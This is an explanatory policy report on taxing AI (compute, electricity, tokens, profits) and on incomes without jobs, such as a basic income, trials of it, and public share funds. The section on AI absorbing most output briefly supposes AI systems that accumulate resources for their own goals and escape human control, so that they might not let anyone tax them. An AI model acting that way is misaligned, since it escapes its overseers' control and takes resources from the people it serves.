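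A compute tax would apply to chips, data centres or the electricity they use. Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, though a data centre may use only part of it for AI. Data-centre operators would pay the tax and pass at least some of it on to AI companies and their customers. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen.

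A tax on the electricity used by data centres would need a very high rate to replace much of the revenue from wages. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on large data centres, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. To match 1% of all US tax revenue, the rate would have to be about 46 cents, far more than the electricity costs. Long before the rate got that high, companies would build data centres elsewhere or find ways to run AI with less computing power.

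### AI usage

AI models process text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and providers usually charge businesses by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, call for research on a token tax that would add a percentage to the bill. With a 10% tax, a customer who buys $1 worth of tokens would pay 10 cents in tax. The cloud company that runs the model would check how many tokens the provider had sold. Like Korinek and Lockwood, Irwin, Wu and Barez would exempt business use.

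A fixed tax per token would quickly become unworkable. Wossnig cites an estimate by the critic Dave Friedman that prices per token have fallen about 200-fold a year. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and the tax is $1, or 10% of the price. If the price falls to five cents, the same $1 tax is 2,000% of the price. AI companies could also change how they divide text so that the same answer contains fewer tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids both problems.

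But a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers buys no tokens, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. A House bill led by Representative Greg Casar would tax such a company if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Auditors would then have to determine why the company had fewer employees.

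A tax on AI usage could also raise much less than the taxes it was meant to replace. The office worker who earns $78,000 a year generates about $11,900 in payroll taxes, plus income tax. If AI did the same job for $10,000, a 3% tax would raise $300 and a 10% tax would raise $1,000. Most of the employer's savings would become higher profits or lower prices, which only broader taxes could reach. A usage tax could still help fund support for displaced workers.

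ITIF objects that taxes on tokens, compute or automation punish firms for becoming more productive. It expects small firms to suffer most because they find it harder to absorb the cost. In the furniture example, suppose a task costs $20 by hand. If a machine does it for $10, a 10% tax raises the machine's cost to $11 and the firm still buys it. If the machine costs $19, the tax raises this to $20.90 and the firm keeps the worker. This suggests that a modest tax would mainly prevent the "so-so" automation that displaces people without making products much cheaper.

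However, the tax would also apply to AI that helps workers, such as software that writes a nurse's notes. ITIF's objection is stronger if the tax rate is high, and in countries where AI is spreading slowly. ITIF argues that South Korea, for example, needs more small firms to use AI.

### Usage and profits that move abroad

Opponents also warn that AI taxes would drive business to other countries. Friedman argues that a tax on American AI companies would in effect subsidise foreign ones, since customers could switch to a foreign model. A government could prevent this by taxing AI based on where the customer is, as many countries do with VAT. American and Chinese models would then face the same tax in the United States. Irwin and colleagues favour this approach partly because it would also raise money for countries without AI companies of their own. A multinational could still avoid the tax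 by moving work abroad, for instance by running its customer service from an office in another country.

Profits are harder to tax. Suppose a British insurer pays an American AI company £100, of which £80 is profit. The insurer deducts the fee from its taxable profit, and the AI company reports its profit in another country, so Britain collects no corporate tax on the £80. Wossnig finds that corporate, robot, compute and token taxes mostly miss profits of this kind. A country that imports AI would have to tax the payment itself, for example with a digital services tax on local sales. At 3%, this would raise £3 from the insurer's payment, though the AI company might raise its price in response.

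ITIF's view that AI would do little harm to public finances assumes that domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains. That assumption may be reasonable for the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, but it is less reasonable for countries that buy most of their AI from abroad.

### If AI systems absorb most of the output

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, a consumption tax no longer raises enough money. A few owners might already have everything they want to buy and reinvest the rest of their income in AI, or AI systems might accumulate resources for their own goals. Either way, the government would have to tax the capital itself.

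Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a tree while it is still growing. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which they put at about 4%. Suppose AI capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year. A 4% tax gives people 48 and leaves 1,152 to keep growing. If people are less willing to wait for higher consumption later, the best rate can be about 11%, which gives them 132 and leaves 1,068. The higher tax provides more at first, but after about 14 years the lower tax would provide more each year.

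Weinzierl is less worried about this stage if people still control the AI. Most countries already tax capital, and he thinks such taxes can make the economic system seem more legitimate. But he asks why an AI that people no longer control would let anyone tax it. Korinek and Lockwood do not answer that question in their model because they assume that the government can collect the tax.

### Proposals from 2026

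American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but no federal one had become law by early December. The table lists the main proposals. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would also pay for higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*).

| Who proposed it | What it would tax | How far it has got | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia lawmakers | Electricity used by data centres | Approved by the legislature | Faivre and Cen |
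| Sen. Bernie Sanders | Leading AI companies, through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares | Introduced in June | Osmonbekov |
| Sen. Mark Warner | Data centres, by ending immediate deductions for equipment | Introduced in July | Leddy |
| Rep. Greg Casar and two colleagues | Large AI companies' tokens or revenue | Introduced in August | Osmonbekov |
| Rep. Andrea Salinas | Electricity used by data centres | Introduced in August | Leddy |
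| Sen. Ron Wyden | Data-centre operators' receipts, with fewer tax breaks | Draft published for comment in August | Leddy |
| Sen. Mark Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Introduced in September | Bramwell |

Casar's bill would charge companies 2% of the value of their AI tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher, and use the money to create jobs in areas such as construction and child care. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. That would bring in more money in a recession, but as with Extended Benefits, the rates might not rise if displaced workers stopped looking for jobs. The House referred the bill to two committees (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026).

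Some technology executives support taxes on their own industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from AI usage, according to Wossnig. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed a 10% tax on token charges and said his company would pay it. OpenAI has suggested that governments may need higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, ITIF reports.

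Ramzanali cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Congress can also pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate. But the bills in the table expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

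## Incomes that do not depend on a job

Even if governments replaced their taxes on wages, people without pay would still need an income. They could live on what they already own, on a regular public payment, or on a share of company profits that the state holds for them. Few Americans own enough today to live without wages. The United States could afford a modest basic income now, and a much larger one if full automation made the country many times richer. Trials of such payments have had fairly encouraging results, but they took place in economies with plenty of jobs, so they are weak evidence about a world where most paid work has ended.

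### What Americans own

A family's net worth is everything it owns minus its debts. The median American family had a net worth of $215,900 in 2025, while the average was $1,241,500, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026). The average is nearly six times as high because a few families own so much. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that the median among the richest tenth was $3.6 million, 31% more than three years earlier.

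If families earned 4% a year after inflation on their whole net worth, the median family would receive about $8,600 a year, and a family with average net worth would receive about $50,000. The $8,600 overstates the cash a typical family would have, because much of its wealth is its home, which saves rent but doesn't provide money for food.

Shares matter most here because their owners receive company profits. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 56% of families owned shares in some form, including through retirement accounts and funds. But the poorer half of households held only 1.1% of all company shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest 1% held 50%, worth about $27.6 trillion, according to a Motley Fool article republished by KBEW 98 Country. These figures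 imply that households in the poorer half own about $9,000 of shares on average, which would bring in $360 a year at 4%.

Younger adults have fewer assets, although they would have to live on them for longer. The table shows the share of adults in each age group who had various assets in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*.

| Asset | 18–24 | 25–54 | 55–64 | 65 and over |
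|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own home | 19% | 57% | 82% | 84% |
| Retirement account, such as a 401(k) | 28% | 63% | 73% | 62% |
| Employer pension with a defined benefit | 5% | 20% | 39% | 52% |
| Shares, bonds or funds outside a retirement account | 18% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

### How long savings would last

In the same survey, 55% of adults said they had set aside enough money to cover three months of expenses. Another 15% could have managed by borrowing, selling something or using other savings, but 30% could not have covered three months by any of these means. Among adults with a family income below $25,000, only 21% had a three-month fund, compared with 75% of those above $100,000. The office worker in the earlier example received benefits for only half of a year-long job search, so even a three-month fund would not have covered the rest.

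Retirement accounts can fill such a gap temporarily. About 55% of families have one, with a median value of $106,000, according to *Americans' retirement savings grow as more families participate in plans* (Revell, 2026). People who withdraw money before age 59½ usually pay income tax on it plus a 10% penalty. If the tax and penalty take a quarter of each withdrawal, a family that spends $4,000 a month would use up $106,000 in about 20 months, leaving nothing in the account for old age.

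Savings can therefore help many families through limited displacement, especially those who had well-paid jobs. They could not support most families for decades.

### The case that people could live well without wages

In *Life after work* (2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue that full automation would make most people much better off even if their wages collapsed. People also receive investment returns, rent and public payments, which could all grow enormously if machines multiplied output. The three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

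They consider a tenfold increase in GDP a conservative estimate of what full automation could achieve. They calculate that if tax revenue grew in proportion, the United States could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying $150,000 to each of about 270 million adults would cost $40.5 trillion a year, or 12.5% of a GDP ten times its current size. If taxes stayed at today's share of GDP, the payments would use half of government revenue. That share is large but not impossible if the government taxed something other than wages.

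Barnett and colleagues also note that rich countries spent less than 10% of GDP on pensions, health care and other social programmes in the early 20th century and now spend 15% to 35%. Most of this money goes to people who work little or not at all, such as the elderly. When machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and people came to see childhood as a time for school and play. Barnett and colleagues think attitudes to adult work could change in the same way.

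Their other example is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous benefits. The minimum pension for a citizen is more than $5,700 a month, and people can retire at 50. After full automation, everyone could be in the position of a Qatari citizen, with robots in place of the migrants. However, most of Qatar's wealth comes from gas, and the migrants cannot claim most of these benefits. The example shows that a group can live well on income it does not work for, but also that the state decides who belongs to the group.

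The optimistic case is weakest on private wealth. Barnett and colleagues expect even a small amount of capital to be enough for a comfortable retirement. Households in the poorer half own an average of $9,000 in shares, which would have to grow a hundredfold to bring in $36,000 a year. That would take 28 years at 18% a year, the economy's growth rate after full automation in Korinek and Suh's simulation. A household that had lost its wages would probably have to sell its shares long before then.

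People who own shares might also miss much of the growth, because new AI companies could replace the firms in an ordinary retirement fund. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a Gini coefficient of 0.75 for American wealth and more than 0.9 for listed shares, where 1 is maximum inequality. Ownership of technology start-ups is even more concentrated.

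Barnett and colleagues accept that people with almost no capital could end up destitute. They think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, whose governments would support them. So for the poorer half of Americans, the argument depends almost entirely on public payments.

### What a basic income would cost

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work or income test. If the United States paid $1,000 a month to each of its 270 million adults, it would spend $3.24 trillion a year. That is about 12% of national income, which is roughly $27 trillion, and about 40% of what all levels of government collect in taxes. If national income doubled and the payment stayed the same, the cost would fall to about 6% of national income.

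The total overstates the policy's cost to most people, because many would pay for their own UBI through higher taxes. National income is about $100,000 per adult, so a 12% tax on all of it would cover the cost. Someone with an income of $30,000 would pay $3,600 and receive $12,000, a gain of $8,400. Someone with $100,000 would break even, and someone with $400,000 would lose $36,000. The actual rate would have to be higher, since some income is hard to tax and people might work or invest less.

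A payment of $12,000 a year is 75% of the poverty line for a single person. At $1,000 a month, it is also less than half the unemployment benefits that the office worker in the earlier example received, so the worker would have less money at first if a UBI replaced those benefits. Paying everyone that worker's former salary of $78,000 would take 78% of national income today, but about 8% if national income grew tenfold. A UBI that replaces a good wage is therefore unaffordable while the economy still depends on human work, but may become affordable if that changes.

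### Trials in the United States, Finland and Kenya

The research organisation OpenResearch began the largest American trial in late 2020. It randomly chose 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low or modest household incomes, averaging around $30,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped fund the trial.

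In 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the payments lowered the share of people with jobs by about two percentage points. Recipients worked roughly 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about eight working days a year. Their income apart from the payments was around $1,500 a year lower, so they kept most of the financial gain. They spent much of the extra time on leisure and showed little sign of moving into better jobs.

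Recipients reported spending about $310 more a month, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more money to relatives and friends. They felt less stressed and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these benefits faded by the second. Recipients went to hospital more often, but the researchers found no improvement in their physical health, even in blood tests. Three years may be too short for money to change the health of people this young.

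In 2017 and 2018, Finland gave 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about the same as their basic unemployment benefit after tax. They could keep the money if they found a job, and they did not have to look for one. In the second year they worked 78 days on average, six more than the comparison group. Some of that difference may have come from stricter rules that Finland introduced for other unemployed people halfway through the trial.

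The Finnish recipients also reported better health, less stress and higher satisfaction with life than the comparison group, rating their satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10 compared with 6.8. But fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, and the comparison group's response rate was even lower, so the people who replied may not have been typical. The trial shows that unemployed people still took jobs when the government stopped making them look for work. It does not show what happens when people with jobs receive a basic income, because all the participants were unemployed at the start.

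In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly began a much longer trial that covers whole villages. Adults in 44 villages receive about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same payments for two years, those in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and those in 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients did not work less overall. Many had moved from working for other people's farms and businesses to running their own.

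Villagers who expected 12 years of payments started more businesses and earned more from them than those who expected only two, even though both groups had received the same amount so far. Many of them joined savings clubs, whose members took turns receiving a larger sum. Recipients ate better, and during the pandemic they were less likely to report hunger, illness or symptoms of depression. The effects on business depend on poverty, however. A small shop may be a good investment in a village where few people have any capital, but displaced accountants in Chicago might not do as well with one.

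### Alaska's permanent dividend

Alaska has paid a dividend to nearly all its residents, including children, every year since 1982. The money comes from a public fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue. The amount was $331 in 1984, $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, so it has never been enough to live on.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska, which began paying residents a yearly dividend in 1982, with a combination of other states that had similar employment before then. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason employment didn't fall is that some people worked less because they had more money, but residents' extra spending created jobs for others. That would be harder to repeat in a highly automated economy, where machines might do most of the work that extra spending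 creates.

Households spend about a quarter of the dividend on everyday goods and services within three months. Researchers have linked larger dividends to slightly higher birth weights, but police record about 14% more incidents involving alcohol or drugs the day after the payment. Monthly payments might avoid that increase.

### How far this evidence goes

These results are good evidence that most people would not give up work as soon as they received a modest income. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen to people who could not find work. Someone who knows that $1,000 a month will stop after three years has a strong reason to keep a job or stay qualified for one. Someone who expects the payment for life, or whose best job offer pays $2 an hour, might choose differently.

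The American and Finnish trials gave money to a few people in large labour markets, so they could not show what would happen if every adult received it. Landlords might raise rents, and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. The trials also did not include the taxes that would fund a national scheme. Kenya's village payments can show some of these effects because nearly everyone in a village receives them, but the money comes from donors abroad rather than taxes.

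Trial participants also lived among people who worked, sent their children to schools that prepare pupils for work, and could go back to work if they missed it. If most jobs disappeared, people would have to build new routines at the same time as everyone around them. Fewer hours of work would hardly matter then, since machines would produce almost everything. The main concerns would be whether the payment was large enough and would last, and how people spent their days.

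### Shares in place of cash

Universal basic capital means giving everyone a share in income-producing assets, either instead of a cash payment or alongside it. A government could hand out shares to individuals or keep them in a public fund that pays dividends. Norway has the largest such fund, worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. It invests the country's oil revenue abroad, and the government spends roughly the fund's expected return, 3% a year, on public services. Alaska's fund is far smaller but pays residents directly.

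Korinek and Lockwood, whom Growiec and colleagues cite, see broad ownership of AI companies as insurance against uncertainty about how far AI will go. Suppose everyone owned $20,000 worth of AI shares with a 4% return. If AI disappointed, the shares would bring in at most $800 a year, but people would still have their wages. If AI took over most work and the shares rose to 20 times their value, they would bring in $16,000 a year when wages had collapsed.

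At today's prices, such a fund would need $300,000 per adult, or $81 trillion, to pay every adult in the United States $12,000 a year from a 4% return. According to CBS News, the richest 1% held about $55 trillion in late 2025, which was 31.7% of all household wealth. The fund would therefore need to equal nearly half of all American household wealth. A fund with a tenth of the shares that households hold could pay each adult about $815 a year, and more if the shares gained value.

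The government could buy shares for the fund with tax revenue, or require companies to issue new ones to it. If a company with 100 shares issued ten more to the fund, the fund would own about 9% of the company, and someone who had owned 1% would now own about 0.91%. Owners might move their companies abroad to avoid this. Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal that would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so that moving the headquarters would not reduce what it owes.

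In Wossnig's simulation, governments that taxed enough to run surpluses gradually built up a public fund of this kind. A government that promised a universal income without enough tax revenue fell into debt that grew faster than the economy. Governments would therefore still need taxes, at least in the fund's early years.

Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to sell their basic capital or buy other people's. When Russia privatised state companies in the 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares. Many people were poor and sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of investors gained control of much of the economy. A displaced worker with rent to pay might also sell their capital cheaply. But under a ban, someone who needs $20,000 for an operation could not use their own capital to pay for it.

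The United States has started something similar on a small scale. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by age 18. Families can add their own money, so children with richer parents will probably end up with much more.

### Payments that keep pace with growth

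A payment that is generous today could become very small compared with an economy that grows quickly. Growiec and colleagues argue that only claims on capital, or payments linked to income from capital, would keep reducing inequality once AI could do every essential task. They begin with a simple description of production:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

Y is output and K is physical capital, which includes robots and chips. G is the thinking that directs these machines, and it can come from people (H) or from AI. The machines and the thinking are each useless without the other.

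Suppose there are 100 robots, and each needs one operator. While only people can do the job and few are available, operators can demand high pay. Once AI can operate every robot, adding another robot still raises output, but adding another human operator or another copy of the AI does not. Nearly all income then goes to whoever owns the robots.

The table shows what this could mean for a UBI that starts at $12,000 a year, assuming that capital receives 40% of national income today, 80% after income has doubled and 95% after it has grown tenfold. All amounts are per adult, in today's dollars.

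| | Today | Income doubles | Income grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | $100,000 | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| UBI fixed at its original value | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| UBI linked to average wages | $12,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| UBI equal to 12% of national income | $12,000 | $24,000 | $120,000 |
| UBI equal to 30% of capital income | $12,000 | $48,000 | $285,000 |

A link to wages would be the worst of the four choices in this example, and it is the one Americans know best. Social Security uses average wages to set starting pensions. This link protects pensioners when wages rise with the economy but would hurt them if wages fell while output grew.

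Someone who owned a fixed share of all capital would automatically receive a fixed share of the income from it. A UBI can match that only if lawmakers write a link to capital income into the rules and keep it there. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly. Linked payments would also fall when profits did, and swings as large as those in Alaska's dividend would be hard on people with no other income. A fund could reduce the swings by paying out an average of several years' returns.

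The argument is theoretical, and Growiec and colleagues do not try to predict amounts. It also depends on which resource is scarce. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that its owners earn almost nothing compared with the owners of hardware, so a UBI funded by a tax on tokens would eventually shrink relative to the economy. Wossnig assumes instead that AI companies keep charging high fees, worth an eighth of output or more. In Barnett's model of falling wages, land is the scarce resource. Nobody knows which of these views will prove right, so a public fund would be safer holding a mix of AI companies, hardware and land than any one of them.

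If AI only helps people work, or can do some essential tasks but not others, Growiec and colleagues expect labour to keep a substantial share of income in the long run. Basic capital would still reduce inequality, but people would not depend on it.

### Bargaining power without work

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that people whose work nobody needs will find it hard to defend their payments. They compare AI with oil. In some oil-rich countries, the government gets its money from oil instead of taxes, so it has little reason to educate people or keep them healthy. Equatorial Guinea became rich in oil while much of its population stayed poor. If AI produced most of the wealth in any country, its government and companies could have just as little reason to invest in its people.

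Workers today can also strike. If a million nurses and drivers stayed at home, they would disrupt hospitals and shops within days and put pressure on the government to negotiate. If machines did their jobs, the same people could still vote and protest, but they could no longer withhold work the country needs.

Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have less political influence than many assume. If the rich controlled policy, they would already have abolished progressive taxes and most social spending. Children, pensioners and disabled people also receive a great deal of public money without working. Norway's example also supports this argument. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it saved the revenue for the whole population.

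These are real counterexamples, but they come from countries where most adults still work and pay tax. Voters support pensions partly because they have paid contributions and expect to grow old themselves. It is uncertain whether that support would survive if a few companies paid nearly all the taxes and could threaten to leave.

Alaska's dividend shows that a payment can last without being secure, even in a democracy where almost everyone receives it. The state has paid the dividend for more than 40 years, and politicians who want to reduce it face angry voters. Yet in 2016, when low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, the governor cut it to $1,022, about half the amount due under the usual formula. The state's supreme court allowed the cut, and lawmakers now decide the amount each year.

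Legal ownership might offer more protection than a payment from the government budget, because courts usually defend property and governments that seize it frighten investors. Timing could matter even more. If Drago and Laine are right, workers should secure a claim on future profits while employers still need them. The claim could cost little at first. Giving the public 1% of capital income would provide about $400 per adult today, but $9,500 if national income grew tenfold under the table's assumptions.

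### Countries that import their AI

Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A country that buys AI from them could lose jobs while much of the money once paid in wages goes abroad. Suppose a country with a national income of 100 taxes wages at 20%. AI takes over work that used to pay 30, and foreign companies charge 25 for the AI. The country's businesses and customers gain only 5 from the lower cost, and its government loses 6 in wage taxes. A 10% tax on the payments to those companies would recover only 2.5.

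The loss can build up over time. Wossnig simulated a country, such as the United Kingdom, that pays foreign owners for AI each year. The owners used part of the money to buy the country's assets and eventually held about 70% of its capital. When their fees grew as AI spread, they eventually owned nearly all of it. A tax on residents' wealth could not reach these owners, because they live abroad.

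Importing countries would still have something to tax. Their residents would buy cheaper goods, and their land and minerals might become more valuable. They could also buy shares in foreign AI companies. Norway has few large technology firms, but its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, so it receives part of American AI profits. If competition between AI companies cut their fees in the example from 25 to 5, the country would keep most of the savings.

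Poor countries have much less money to invest. A fund that paid every Kenyan adult $22.50 a month, the amount GiveDirectly pays, would need about $6,750 per adult at a 4% return, which is about three times Kenya's annual output per person. Paying the same amount to 30 million Kenyan adults would cost roughly $8 billion a year, or 0.025% of American GDP, which rich countries could easily afford.

No government has a duty to pay citizens of other countries, and those citizens cannot vote in its elections. Growiec and colleagues cite calls for a global UBI and note that international cooperation would also stop owners from moving capital to wherever taxes are lowest. The United States sharply reduced its foreign aid in 2025, which gives little reason to expect such payments soon. Barnett and colleagues describe the risk of destitution as small only for high-income democracies, where a minority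 of the world's people live.

### Whether cash could replace health coverage

A large enough cash payment could cover food and rent for most people, but it is a poor substitute for public health insurance. Someone who paid the average annual premium for single coverage, $9,804, out of a UBI of $12,000 a year would have $183 a month left for everything else.

Raising the payment would not solve the problem, because some people need far more care than others. Suppose nine people each need $1,000 of care and one needs $91,000, an average of $10,000. If the government gives each person $10,000, the nine will each have $9,000 left over and the sick person will be $81,000 short.

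If they used the cash to buy insurance, an insurer that knew who was sick would charge that person about $91,000. If the law required the same price for everyone, some healthy people would go without insurance, which would raise the price for the rest. The government could require everyone to buy insurance, or it could subsidise the premiums, but it would then be running much of a public insurance system again.

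There is still a serious argument for giving people cash instead of health coverage. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide which low-income adults could apply for Medicaid, which let researchers compare winners and losers. Amy Finkelstein and two colleagues later estimated that recipients valued Medicaid at between 50 cents and $1.20 for each dollar of its net cost. If the lower figure is right, many would have preferred the money. One reason is that hospitals already treated some uninsured people without charging them the full price. Hospitals would find it harder to provide that care if millions more people lost their insurance.

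Unless Congress also changed the health insurance rules when it introduced a UBI, people receiving the same payment could have full coverage in one state and none in another. In a state that has not expanded Medicaid, a single adult whose only income was a UBI of $12,000 a year would be below the poverty line and could not get a Marketplace subsidy. In an expansion state, the same person would qualify for Medicaid, and the UBI might count as the $580 in monthly income that meets the new work requirement.
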